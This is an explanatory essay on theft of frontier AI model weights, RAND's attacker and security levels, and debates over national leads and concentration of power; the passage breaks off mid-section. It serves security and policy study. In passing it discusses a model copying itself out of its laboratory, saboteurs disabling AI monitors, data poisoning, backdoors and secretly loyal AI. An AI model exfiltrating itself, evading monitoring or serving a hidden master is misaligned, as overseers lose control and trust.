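# Model theft and laboratory security: what they mean for AI timelines and the concentration of power

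## What can be stolen from an AI laboratory, and how protection is graded

Model theft is the unauthorised copying of a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model from the company that built it. Frontier laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable models, have the most to lose. Each spends years and very large sums developing a model, but the finished model is a computer file, and anyone who copies it can be using it within days. Laboratory security is everything a company does to prevent this, including encryption, guards at the data centre and checks on its own staff.

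Model theft matters beyond the companies, because the leading company has no real lead if a rival firm or a foreign state can take its model whenever it likes. That affects how fast everyone moves towards more capable systems, and how many governments, firms and people control them.

### The weights

An AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts text, images or sound well, and the finished weights hold what the model has learned. Most copies are stored in data centres, but Thiergart (2025) noted in *Security*, a talk on protecting weights, that some researchers still kept copies on their own laptops.

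The frontier laboratories do not disclose the size of their newest models, but an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download) gives a fair idea. The Chinese company Moonshot AI lists 2.8 trillion parameters, another word for weights, for its model Kimi K3. Lambda, a cloud provider that runs the model, lists the file at about 1.56 terabytes. That fits on one two-terabyte drive, and an office connection of one gigabit per second would carry it in about three and a half hours. The copy is as good as the original, which stays where it was, so the owner may notice nothing. Once a copy is out, nobody can call it back. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research institute RAND (2024) counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta lost control of a language model this way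 in 2023, and the French company Mistral did in early 2024.

Making a model's weights is expensive compared with running the finished model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. At that price, GPT-4's training budget would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Both models are now old, and training was only part of their cost. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who was lead author on the RAND study, said that a thief avoids spending at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably much more once talent and infrastructure are counted.

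To use a stolen file, the thief also needs the model's architecture, the arrangement in which the numbers combine. This is the smallest obstacle, since RAND thinks an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights themselves, and an engineer can memorize it. Chips are harder to get. Lambda runs Kimi K3 on a cluster of 16 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work), and Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) quotes the developer's advice to use 64 or more. Many companies could rent that many. The thief also needs engineers, and time for them to get the model working. A stolen model would not come with instructions, as Kimi K3 does, and the work would go more slowly if the laboratory had built the model around unusual chips or in-house software.

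A small team can run a model on a few dozen chips, but selling it to the public or running thousands of copies to do research takes far more. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short survey of motives, Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia could not undercut OpenAI with a stolen model because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. The value of a stolen model therefore depends heavily on how much compute (chips and running time) the thief already controls.

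Laboratories train their models to refuse dangerous requests and monitor their own servers for misuse. Thiergart and Banerjee both point out that a thief can train the refusals away. A stolen copy also runs outside the developer's servers, so the developer cannot control who uses it, or for what.

### Four kinds of loss

Someone who steals the weights gets one finished model. The thief can use it almost immediately and train it further, but it becomes outdated as the leader builds better ones.

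A laboratory can also lose its algorithmic insights, the methods and design knowledge that make training more effective. These don't give the thief a working model, but they help with every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the necessary chips, data and engineers. They are also much smaller than the weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up study from the same institute, that some of the field's most valuable ideas could leak through an overheard phone call. Banerjee expects stolen weights to reveal the architecture but little else about how the laboratory made the model, so a thief would largely have to steal the insights separately. He allows an exception for a model that its developer trained on internal documents, since a thief might get it to repeat them.

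The third kind of loss, distillation, requires no break-in. A rival asks a model many questions, often through the ordinary paid service, and trains its own model on the answers. The rival gains part of the original's ability without obtaining its weights. RAND includes distillation among the ways of attacking a model because its study covers mimicry as well as copying. Even perfect security for the weights doesn't prevent distillation, but it helps to limit how many questions each customer may ask and to look for suspicious patterns in them.

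An attacker can also sabotage a laboratory without taking anything, by corrupting the training data or tampering with the model, so that the laboratory ends up with a worse system or loses weeks finding the fault. RAND's study leaves sabotage out because it deals only with confidentiality. Thiergart thinks the danger of sabotage grows as rivals draw level, since a state whose models are equally good has little to gain from theft and a lot to gain from delaying its competitor. She thinks the temptation would rise steeply with automated AI research, when AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. A laboratory that lost a few weeks then might never catch up. She offers this as a possibility, and there is no experience yet to check it against.

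One intrusion can cause several of these losses. Banerjee assumes that anyone able to take the weights has probably taken many of the insights too, and Thiergart warns that stolen methods make later sabotage better informed.

### How RAND grades attackers and defences

Most discussion of the subject now uses the vocabulary of RAND's 2024 study. The study draws on public records of past attacks and on interviews with 32 experts, including national security officials, security staff at frontier AI companies and specialists in insider threats. An insider is anyone with authorised access to a laboratory's systems, whether loyal, bribed, coerced or planted. The study proceeds in four steps.

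It first sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

Next it lists the ways in which an attacker could reach the weights. A method qualified if there was evidence that somebody had used it against a real system. It also qualified if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several of them vouched for real cases that had never become public. This produced 38 attack vectors in nine categories:

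- running unauthorised code on the laboratory's machines;
- compromising existing credentials;
- undermining the access control system;
- bypassing the main security system altogether, for example through a less secure copy of the data;
- attacks specific to AI, including distillation;
- gaining access to protected data or networks, including by eavesdropping;
- physical access to buildings and equipment;
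- attacks through suppliers;
- human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion and planted job candidates.

The first four are conventional cybersecurity. The experts largely agreed about them but disagreed much more about spies, suppliers and physical access, which fewer people have studied publicly.

In the third step, the experts scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They assumed the target was an average technology company with typical defences. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weakest classes and higher for at least one of the two strongest. A company that prepares only for criminals may therefore have no defence against those eight.

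Finally, RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each by the class of attacker it should stop. It placed each protective measure in the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the attack method it counters, then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts. The table matches the security levels to the attacker classes. Its figures come from the definitions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint.

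| Attacker class | Typical operation | People | Duration | Budget, up to | Level that answers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks | 1, with some expertise | Several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers working opportunistically | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates and industrial spies; also insiders, who have less money but real access | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | SL3 |
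| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | SL5 |

The budgets cover only what an attacker spends on a single operation. They exclude the state infrastructure, legal cover and means of intercepting communications that attackers at OC4 and OC5 already have.

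The classes describe operations, and one government can mount operations of more than one class. The top cyber-capable nations can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. Whether a laboratory needs SL4 or SL5 therefore depends on how badly some government wants its model, which will presumably change as the models improve.

Each level includes the protections of those below it. SL1 is sound office practice, with access controls and multifactor login. At SL2, the lab keeps the weights only on servers and tracks every copy, but this level does not cover insiders, whom RAND ranks among the biggest risks there. At SL3, fewer people have direct access to the weights, and the rest work through software that makes copying difficult. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a December 2026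 Financial Times story that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3.

SL4 isolates the storage and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave it, so larger models take longer to steal. At one megabyte per second, copying Kimi K3 would take 18 days. The experts disagreed about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought them ineffective and a serious hindrance to normal work. SL5 keeps all weights except those in production use on a network with no outside connection, and it requires eight independent layers of security, compared with two for SL3. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and Thiergart co-leads a task force that wants to give American laboratories the option of reaching it.

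### What a security level claims

A security level is a judgement about which attackers a system can withstand. Saying that a laboratory has reached SL3 means that it can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The level does not measure how likely somebody is to steal the weights this year, because that also depends on who tries and how often.

Repeated attempts can make theft much more likely. If each operation succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For example, if each attempt has a one in fifty chance of success, the chance of at least one success in fifty attempts is about 64 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real attempts are not independent, since both sides learn from each one. But RAND also cautions that its feasibility scores refer to a single operation. It is also possible to overestimate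 the risk, because a laboratory at SL2 may keep its weights for years if no capable attacker is interested in it.

The upper levels are also less certain than the lower ones. A system at SL1 to SL4 is defined as one that "can likely thwart" the matching attackers, while an SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. The experts mostly agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top levels. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop anybody, and others that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND presents its lists of measures as estimated minimums, not a compliance standard. These minimums may be too low, because many of the national security experts in the study said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a list that relies on known cases will miss some.

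Strength in one category of the scale does not make up for weakness in another, so a company with excellent software defences can still lose its weights to a bribed employee. RAND mostly assumes that a state attacker is foreign and works in secret. Where a country's intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets, RAND expects laboratories there to find it much harder to protect themselves.

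### The lead and the concentration of power

The lead is the number of months a follower needs to match the leader's current capability. Its length depends on which capability is measured. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general capability index. For cyber capabilities alone, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives a gap of six to seven months. Neither figure counts models that laboratories have built but not yet released, so the true lead may be longer.

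The value of stolen weights also depends on the laboratory's lead. If open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, Banerjee notes, stolen frontier weights add little to what anyone can download for free. He sees more value in an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. His example is a future system that makes a laboratory's researchers five times as productive. A country that stole it could use it in its own programme and might overtake the leader. With automated AI research, the thief's gain could keep growing, rather than being the one-time gain of a few months that an ordinary theft brings.

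Power concentration means that a few people, firms or governments control advanced AI and others cannot check them. It can arise among states, when one country has capabilities that no other can match, or among companies, when one or two firms supply everyone else. It can also arise inside a single company, when a few executives or engineers decide what the most capable systems do, and colleagues, boards and regulators cannot see or stop it.

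Theft does not affect all of these in the same way. If a government steals a model and keeps the theft secret, one more state has the capability, but the number of companies on the market and the number of people in charge at the laboratory it stole from stay the same. If the thief publishes the weights instead, anybody with enough chips can run them. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to do this because publishing the weights would reveal the theft.

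Some of RAND's experts insisted that model weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Limiting access reduces the number of people who can steal the weights, but it may also reduce the number who know what the company is doing with its best model. A laboratory could, however, tightly restrict copying and still let many people see how it uses the system.

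Security therefore affects the course of AI indirectly. It influences who holds a given model, which changes the lead by an amount that depends on the chips and know-how of whoever took the model. The lead in turn affects how fast each side moves, but it could speed them up or slow them down. A leader who feels safe may spend months on testing or use that time to pull further ahead, and a follower who can no longer steal may give up or spend more on its own research. The speed of development and the number of holders then determine who can check whom, and how much time they have to do it.

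## Securing the weights to hold the lead, or planning for their loss

In 2024 and early 2025, two researchers drew different conclusions from the same weak defences. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, argued that the United States must secure its laboratories before they build models that could decide a war. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, expected China to steal the key early models anyway and asked what differences would remain between the two countries afterwards. Both want better security, but they disagree about how far a government can count on it, and therefore about whether to rely on guarding models or on having more chips than anyone else.

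### Aschenbrenner's case for securing the lead

Aschenbrenner makes his case in "Lock Down the Labs" (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do the intellectual work of a skilled person, and superintelligence, which would far surpass any person. The case has five premises:

1. Superintelligence will decide military competition between states, and a lead of even a few months could give one side a decisive advantage.
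2. A finished model is a file, and the methods behind it fit into a conversation, so a state can steal what took its rival years and vast sums to produce.
3. A state that steals a model capable of doing AI research can automate its own research at once, even from far behind, and the leader's advantage disappears.
4. A lead gives the leader time to make its systems safe, which neither side has in a neck-and-neck race.
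5. Security against the strongest states takes years to build, because it needs new hardware, differently designed data centres and several rounds of trial and correction.

He concludes that the work has to begin years before the decisive models exist.

He thought the weights of 2024 mattered little, because stealing GPT-4 without the methods behind it would not have helped China much. He considered the methods more urgent, because laboratories were already developing those that AGI would depend on. He estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year. Over three or four years, that compounds to a factor of roughly 30 to 100, which fits his claim that the secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times more compute to a rival. He also estimates that American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China, perhaps triple Chinese laboratories'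 compute costs. On those figures, leaking one year of algorithmic progress would offset the controls.

This assumes that the rival finds few good methods of its own. Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets. Epoch AI put the gap between closed and open-weight models at only about four months. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, counted at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight systems. Leaks could explain so small a gap, but so could good Chinese research.

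His fourth premise depends on what the leader does with the time, since a lead makes caution possible but does not guarantee it. He writes that a country with a lead of one or two years could spend an extra six months on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It could also direct its systems to work on defences against newly invented weapons. With a lead of one or two months, it would have to race through the same period, and he expects China to skip precautions in such a race.

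Aschenbrenner thinks laboratories can defend their methods, because perhaps only a few dozen people at a company need the implementation details of a given breakthrough, and an employer can vet and monitor that many. Quantitative trading firms already keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour. The weights are harder to protect. He cites an unnamed security expert who thought that even after an all-out private effort to secure AGI weights, China could probably still steal them if doing so were its top priority. The expert thought only something close to a government project would bring the chance below ten per cent. This is one person's estimate, and RAND's experts disagreed on the point.

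He is somewhat reassured by his belief that the Chinese leadership did not yet see AGI as that important. Defences only have to stay ahead of spies' actual efforts, so a laboratory could deal with ordinary economic espionage first and add protection as the attacks grew.

Aschenbrenner also answers two objections. The first is that strict security would slow American laboratories down. He replies that a company which accepted a 10 per cent slowdown alone might lose ground to its competitors, but if they all accepted it, the country would keep nine tenths of its speed and stop giving away the results. He adds that tightening security suddenly, just before superintelligence, would slow the laboratories much more. The second objection is that American firms could lose their secrets and still stay just ahead. He answers that China may be able to build data centres faster, so equal models would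 be enough for it to win, and that Russia, Iran and North Korea would have the models too.

Aschenbrenner's historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard wanted Enrico Fermi to keep his measurements of graphite secret, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. German physicists made a faulty measurement, had nothing to check it against, and turned to heavy water instead, a mistake that Aschenbrenner thinks doomed their programme. The example shows that withholding results can slow a rival down. Preventing espionage proved harder, and Soviet spies later obtained the bomb's design from inside the American project despite its military security.

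### Protecting unreleased models

Aschenbrenner worries most about models that can do AI research, which laboratories will be using before the public sees them. Delaney and Acharya (2025) explain in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that a rival that waits for a model's release before stealing it gets something several months old and remains behind. To catch up, it has to steal the model while the laboratory is still testing it. Their example is an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard in a leading mathematics competition in 2025 and that the company meant to hold back for months. They expect companies to hold back more models like this, because a firm whose AI speeds up its own research has little reason to sell the same tool to competitors.

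Covino and Delaney write in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an article for the security news site The Cipher Brief, that China could put such a model to military use. The model could help hackers find unknown software flaws, or help Chinese developers build their next models. They also describe a way round the chip shortage, called "take and transfer", in which Chinese developers would distil the stolen model into smaller, cheaper ones, as DeepSeek did with its own R1 model. The developers could then offer similar abilities at much lower prices.

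"Take and transfer" weakens the argument that a thief without many chips gains little, but it doesn't remove the leader's advantage in chips. The leader can shrink its models in the same way. Each side would then get more work out of every chip, and the side with more chips would still get more work in total.

Acharya and Delaney point out in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that a future model might try to copy itself out of the laboratory. Strong protections that stop a thief from moving an internal model's weights would also hinder such an attempt.

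The government may know little about these systems. Covino and Delaney warn that Chinese hackers could end up knowing more about advanced American AI than American security leaders do. An executive order of June 2026 partly addresses this. According to the America First Policy Institute, it lets federal agencies test powerful new models for up to 30 days before their planned release to trusted partners. But participation is voluntary, and the timetable depends on a planned release, so agencies may learn little about a model that a laboratory intends to keep for itself.

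*Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) proposes that companies list every model they use internally and assess the risk of each. Any model riskier than the company's best public one would get protection strong enough to stop at least OC4 attackers. The list would include models trained to misbehave for research, as well as versions used for testing that have no safety training and therefore no refusals for a thief to remove.

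In April 2026, Anthropic began a limited release of its model Mythos Preview to selected users. That same day, a group of unauthorised users reached the model through a contractor's access. Being able to use a model is much less than copying its weights, but the incident shows that a weakness at a supplier can let outsiders reach a restricted model.

Protecting a few models costs less than protecting everything. But the riskiest models include those that researchers use all day to build the next system, so restrictions on them interfere with the company's most valuable work. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends surveying staff about what they would want from a more secure workplace, and warns that proposals which ignore the cost will lead to inaction.

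### Nevo's case for a national sprint

Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, gives two reasons why AI companies don't spend enough on security themselves. First, a company suffers only a fraction of the harm when an attack succeeds. For example, a foreign state might plant a hidden flaw in a model to exploit in a future war, without affecting the company's peacetime profits. Second, a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that spend less. Delaney and Acharya add that some security work, such as repairing free software that the whole industry uses, benefits everybody, so each company is tempted to leave it to the others.

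Anthropic has since acted largely in line with this argument. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends to the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that SL4 is now one of these recommendations, although Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place.

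Nevo also argues that if American security came to depend tomorrow on protecting AI models from hostile states, the country would still be years away from being able to do it. Attackers can use new AI tools as soon as they have them, while defenders often need evaluations and approvals first. He therefore proposes a two-to-three-year sprint, led by the White House, to work on hardware, software, staff, buildings and shared security operations. It would end with government-owned data centres costing tens of billions of dollars.

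He responds to worries about speed by proposing what he calls optionality, in which government and industry would develop the tools for SL5 now and decide later whether to use them. Developing them does not in itself slow research, and the country could raise its security quickly if a model turned out to matter.

The plan also offers a way out of a dilemma that Aschenbrenner describes. A laboratory close to superintelligence but years from adequate security could press ahead, and so hand the result to China, or wait and risk its lead. Nevo wants small secure facilities that could run a model but not train one, partly so that the government has somewhere to move a model in an emergency if its importance becomes clear only after training. A 2026 report on automated AI research from the Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank that published his essay, makes a related recommendation for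 weight-protection guidelines, which the government would first test in its own facility.

Nevo's plan to keep SL5 as an option helps only if a lab can adopt it in time, which may be difficult if Aschenbrenner is right that high security takes practice. Staff who had never worked under SL5 restrictions would have to learn them just when the lab urgently needed them, and much of the delay Nevo hopes to avoid would come then.

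### Greenblatt's forecast

In early 2025, DeepSeek's new models convinced many people that China was closer behind the United States than they had thought. Greenblatt replied in *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* that he had not expected the gap to last anyway. He thought that if powerful AI came soon, American companies would have inadequate security and China would probably steal their models and algorithmic insights. Likewise, if Chinese companies were ahead and kept their weights private, he would expect the United States to steal them.

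His forecast uses stages that he defines in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*. A "10x AI" helps an AI company as much as having its employees work ten times faster would.

| Stage | What the AI can do | Security he expects | Outcome he expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x AI | Seems about as smart as a median engineer at a top AI company, with far more knowledge and speed | Perhaps SL3 or lower | Easy to steal; rivals are somewhat likely to see that it is worth stealing, but may not make it a top priority |
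| AI that outperforms top human experts | Beats them at virtually all work a person can do remotely, at least twice as fast and at no more than five times the cost | Perhaps SL4 or lower | Rivals are more aware of its value and probably steal it |
| Very superhuman AI | Greatly exceeds people at virtually all mental work | Higher, partly because AI systems help with security | Rivals may make an unprecedented effort, but probably fail |

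These are one person's judgements, and he gives no numerical probabilities for the thefts. If they are right, China gets a model that can replace human experts, which is close to the theft Aschenbrenner fears most.

A 10x AI would not make progress ten times faster, because research also needs compute. Greenblatt assumes that two fifths of AI progress comes from software, and his rough estimates follow this formula:

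Overall speed-up = 3/5 + 2/5 × [1 + (*Y* − 1)(1 − *t*)]

Here *Y* is how many times faster employees effectively work, and *t* is the share of the gain lost to a shortage of compute. With *Y* at 10 and no shortage, progress is 4.6 times as fast. If the shortage removes half the gain, progress is 2.8 times as fast. Greenblatt's best guess is 3.2 times. A thief with fewer chips would have a larger *t*, so the same stolen model would speed up the thief's research less.

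Greenblatt expects three things to distinguish countries that have the same models: how much compute they have, how long they take to adapt to a stolen model, and how well they use it. He ranks compute first because AI systems can help a country with the other two. The definition of a 10x AI already allows some time for integration, such as six months. A thief would also need some of that time, though probably less if its engineers had built good models of their own, as DeepSeek's had.

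Export controls that only make large training runs difficult would not stop a country from using a stolen model, since it would not need to repeat the training. The controls would also have to cover the chips that run finished models.

Greenblatt still considers even small improvements in security important, and he wants a high level of protection before superintelligence at the latest, preferably sooner. But he concedes that strong Chinese laboratories make security look less attractive, because the lead it protects is smaller and a thief needs less time to adapt.

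His forecast also gives people who want to secure the lead a reason to act early. Suppose a company with weak security builds a 10x AI for ordinary commercial reasons, and China steals it. The American government then secures the company so China cannot steal later models. China still has a system that greatly speeds up its research, and the United States has to rush towards much more powerful systems to stay ahead. If the security had been ready a little sooner, the United States would have had a larger lead, a stronger position in negotiations and more time before it built the most dangerous systems.

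### Compute as the advantage that theft leaves in place

Somebody who copies a model's weights does not get the chips that run it. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), the researcher Lennart Heim writes about fair competition, not theft, but his argument applies to both. He expected Chinese models to match American ones that year and thought this would matter less than people feared, because the United States had far more total computing capacity. He puts the American share at 77 per cent and the Chinese share at 12, a ratio of about six to one, although he also says the United States has roughly ten times as much.

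Heim compares compute with factory equipment. A firm with one production line can make an excellent product, but it can't make many units and has little capacity left to try new products. Likewise, China can concentrate enough chips on one project to train a competitive model, but it cannot support as many leading companies, run as many experiments or serve as many users. Heim likens AI systems to "virtual employees", whose number depends on the available chips. A country with ten times the compute can put about ten times as many to work in drug discovery, logistics or AI research, and the economic benefit builds up over time.

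By this reasoning, theft gives China an equally capable model but not the compute to run as many copies of it. Anthropic supports the premise in its 2026 paper on two scenarios for 2028, where it writes that democracies still have a substantial lead in compute, which it considers the most important ingredient for developing frontier models. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has an interest in the controls that limit their supply of compute.

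People who want to secure the lead doubt that the US compute advantage will last. Delaney and Acharya argue that China has better energy infrastructure and is more willing to build at scale, so stealing a model that automates research could give it the advantage. Aschenbrenner thinks China would find it much easier than the US to build a 100-gigawatt cluster. But data centres also need chips. Heim estimates that China might need 300,000 of its best chips to match 100,000 leading American ones, so its energy supply can make up for inefficient chips only if its factories can produce enough of them.

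China has also obtained many chips despite the controls. Heim says the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced about three million chip dies (the pieces of silicon that contain a chip's circuits) for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company. Together, the dies offer about as much computing power as a million Nvidia H100 chips. Errors in the 2022 rules had earlier let Nvidia sell slightly altered chips to China, and Chinese companies stockpiled several years' supply of advanced memory after news of coming restrictions leaked. Heim still thinks the controls have slowed China substantially.

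A policy that plans for the loss of models therefore has to protect chips instead, and governments have not protected them very well. Chips are easier to protect than weights in one respect, because a smuggler needs twice as many chips to get twice the computing power, while a thief who copies the weights once can run them on every chip they have.

Heim's argument also depends on timing. The advantage he describes grows as more of the economy uses AI, while Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could settle a military contest. One reader of Greenblatt's article asked who would win if two countries had the same superintelligence, but one had ten times the compute and the other five times as many drones. Heim's argument is about economic strength, so it doesn't answer that question.

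### Why security matters even if states get through

Security against other attackers is still useful even if a laboratory expects the strongest states to succeed. A government that steals a model may share it with allies, but it has its own reasons to keep it from terrorists and will probably guard it against its enemies. A laboratory that can stop criminal gangs and weaker states therefore keeps the number of holders small, even if it cannot stop China. It also reduces the number of groups that can tamper with its systems.

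Even perfect security would not make a lead permanent. If powerful AI arrives soon and no company has a method that others cannot find, several American and Chinese groups might build comparable systems within a year of the first. Security would then give the leader less than a year, and governments would have to use that time to decide who may build such systems. That is shorter than the lead of one or two years that Aschenbrenner wants. He would presumably answer that the others could catch up so fast only because the leader had been leaking its methods.

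Sabotage threatens both plans, and an attacker could cause a catastrophe with a model it never stole. Because the weights are large, limiting how much data leaves a secure network protects them. But researchers must keep bringing in data to train and test the model, and harmful material can enter with it. Delaney and Acharya cite a 2023 study in which researchers manipulated a model's output by adding as few as 100 corrupted examples to its training data. If a laboratory uses one model to help train the next, the damage could pass to every successor.

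If an advanced model would act against its developers given the chance, the laboratory relies on other systems to monitor it, and a saboteur only has to disable those. If the model is trustworthy, the laboratory will probably monitor it less closely, and a saboteur would only have to make one copy untrustworthy. This may be easier than stealing the weights, given how readily people get today's models to ignore their safety training. States gain more from a working copy than from sabotage, so they are more likely to attempt theft. But a laboratory that became very hard to steal from might face more sabotage, and a large stock of chips would not protect it if the model running on them were corrupted.

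### The facts in dispute

The choice between the two plans depends on how likely theft is, what the thief gains from it and what it costs to prevent.

Aschenbrenner and Greenblatt agree more about how likely theft of the weights is now than about how likely it will be later. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied OpenAI's and Anthropic's protection, supports the Financial Times rating of the two companies. She puts them slightly short of SL3, Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Daily Sabah notes that Reuters could not independently verify the Financial Times story. If Rosen is right, security is about where Greenblatt expected it to be when a 10x AI arrives. Aschenbrenner thinks a crash programme with government help could still be ready in time, while Greenblatt expects capabilities to stay ahead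 of security until models are very superhuman. The best evidence for deciding between them would be whether a laboratory reaches SL4 before or after it has a 10x AI. Aschenbrenner also predicted that key methods would leak to China by mid-2026, but outsiders can't easily check this because successful spies keep their thefts secret.

The thief's gain depends on how much AI research needs compute. If research is limited mainly by good ideas and skilled work, a stolen automated researcher could help a country with few chips nearly catch up with the leader, much as Aschenbrenner fears. If it is limited mainly by the chips needed to run experiments, the country with six or ten times the compute would still pull ahead. Greenblatt's range for a 10x AI, from 2.8 to 4.6 times faster progress, reflects this uncertainty even for a company with plenty of chips.

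Whether strong security is worth the slowdown it causes depends on the size of the lead. Suppose the slowdown is 10 per cent, as in Aschenbrenner's example, and lasts two years, so that the leader loses 2.4 months of progress. Suppose also that security reduces the chance of theft to one in ten, and that a theft wipes out the whole lead. A leader four months ahead would then have an expected lead of 0.9 × (4 − 2.4), or about 1.4 months. Security would increase its expected lead only if the chance of theft without it were above 64 per cent. For a leader twelve months ahead, the threshold is 28 per cent.

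The two years and the one in ten are invented, and nobody has measured the 10 per cent. But the comparison shows why Greenblatt thinks competitive Chinese laboratories weaken the case for security, and why Delaney and Acharya stress unreleased models, which may be further ahead than public ones. If Nevo is right that the country can develop the tools without slowing anyone down, the threshold is even lower until a laboratory has to use them. The calculation includes only the lead over one rival, so it leaves out the value of keeping the weights from North Korea or a terrorist group. That would be worth doing even with no lead over China.

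## The case that secrecy puts power in too few hands

Aschenbrenner and Greenblatt both consider who might steal a model from an American laboratory, but other writers worry more about the people who already control it. Measures against theft can leave a few executives or officials with a system that nobody else can inspect, and a more capable system gives them more power over everyone else.

People who share this worry disagree about the remedy. Researchers who study political power want several trusted parties, such as auditors and legislators, to share control of the most dangerous models. Supporters of open-weight models would rather publish the weights.

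### How protection removes witnesses

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the political argument, starting from the fact that leaders need other people to carry out their orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can resign and employees can go to the press. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Someone whose AI systems could do such work would not have to persuade all those people that it was acceptable.

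Security concentrates power further when it reduces the number of people who can use a model. In 2025, employees at the leading companies could use versions with few safeguards. Davidson and colleagues expect companies to restrict this access as models become more dangerous, but they doubt that the restrictions would bind a chief executive. A chief executive could demand unmonitored access to save time or reduce legal liability, and a head of state could demand it citing national security. A rule meant to stop spies might then shut out most staff and leave the most powerful people with full access.

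Outsiders would also know less. If a company announces what an unreleased model can do, thieves can judge whether it is worth stealing, so the company has a real security reason to keep quiet. Hadshar adds that it may be hard to share information about capabilities without leaking sensitive details. A company might also keep its training data and the model's inner workings from auditors, citing safety, national security or trade secrets. Davidson and colleagues noted in April 2025 that nothing obliged companies to tell the public what their internal models could do, although some had made voluntary commitments.

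Automated AI research would further reduce the number of witnesses. Researchers have access to the best models because their work requires it. Once AI systems do that work, researchers would lose access under an ordinary need-to-know rule, perhaps leaving only senior leaders with it. Those leaders could direct an enormous AI workforce with no colleague close enough to the work to refuse an order or report it.

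Strong protection may also tie a laboratory to one government, because both Nevo and Aschenbrenner expect the strongest protection to need government help. A company that relies on officials for vetting, guards and buildings would probably find it hard to refuse when they ask for its best model. Hadshar warns that stricter government oversight could stop a company from seizing power while making it easier for officials to do so. Davidson and colleagues therefore also want legislatures and courts involved, and they oppose a single national project unless other risks make it necessary.

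The early steps are already visible. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected users, and OpenAI planned to hold back its mathematics model for months. But companies also restrict models to prevent misuse or protect their sales, and neither case shows executives shutting out their own colleagues. The later steps would require more automation than any laboratory has achieved.

### Exclusive access and secret loyalties

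Exclusive access means that one person or a small group can use capabilities that nobody else has. The danger depends on how far their model is ahead of everyone else's. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that, in the first four months after AI research becomes fully automated, better software alone would bring three years of progress at recent rates. A four-month lead would then be as large as the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. This is one researcher's estimate of something that has never happened, but it explains why he and his co-authors care so much about models that companies use only internally.

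A group with exclusive access could design weapons without hiring workers who might talk, or hack into autonomous weapons that the army already has. It would not have to defeat the whole army, because a small force can succeed if the other forces don't intervene. In 1967, 60 soldiers removed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

An AI system has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve its institution but actually works for somebody else. This goes further than a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave on a few chosen inputs. A secretly loyal system would pursue its master's interests in situations that nobody had planned for. Davidson and colleagues describe how such a loyalty could spread:

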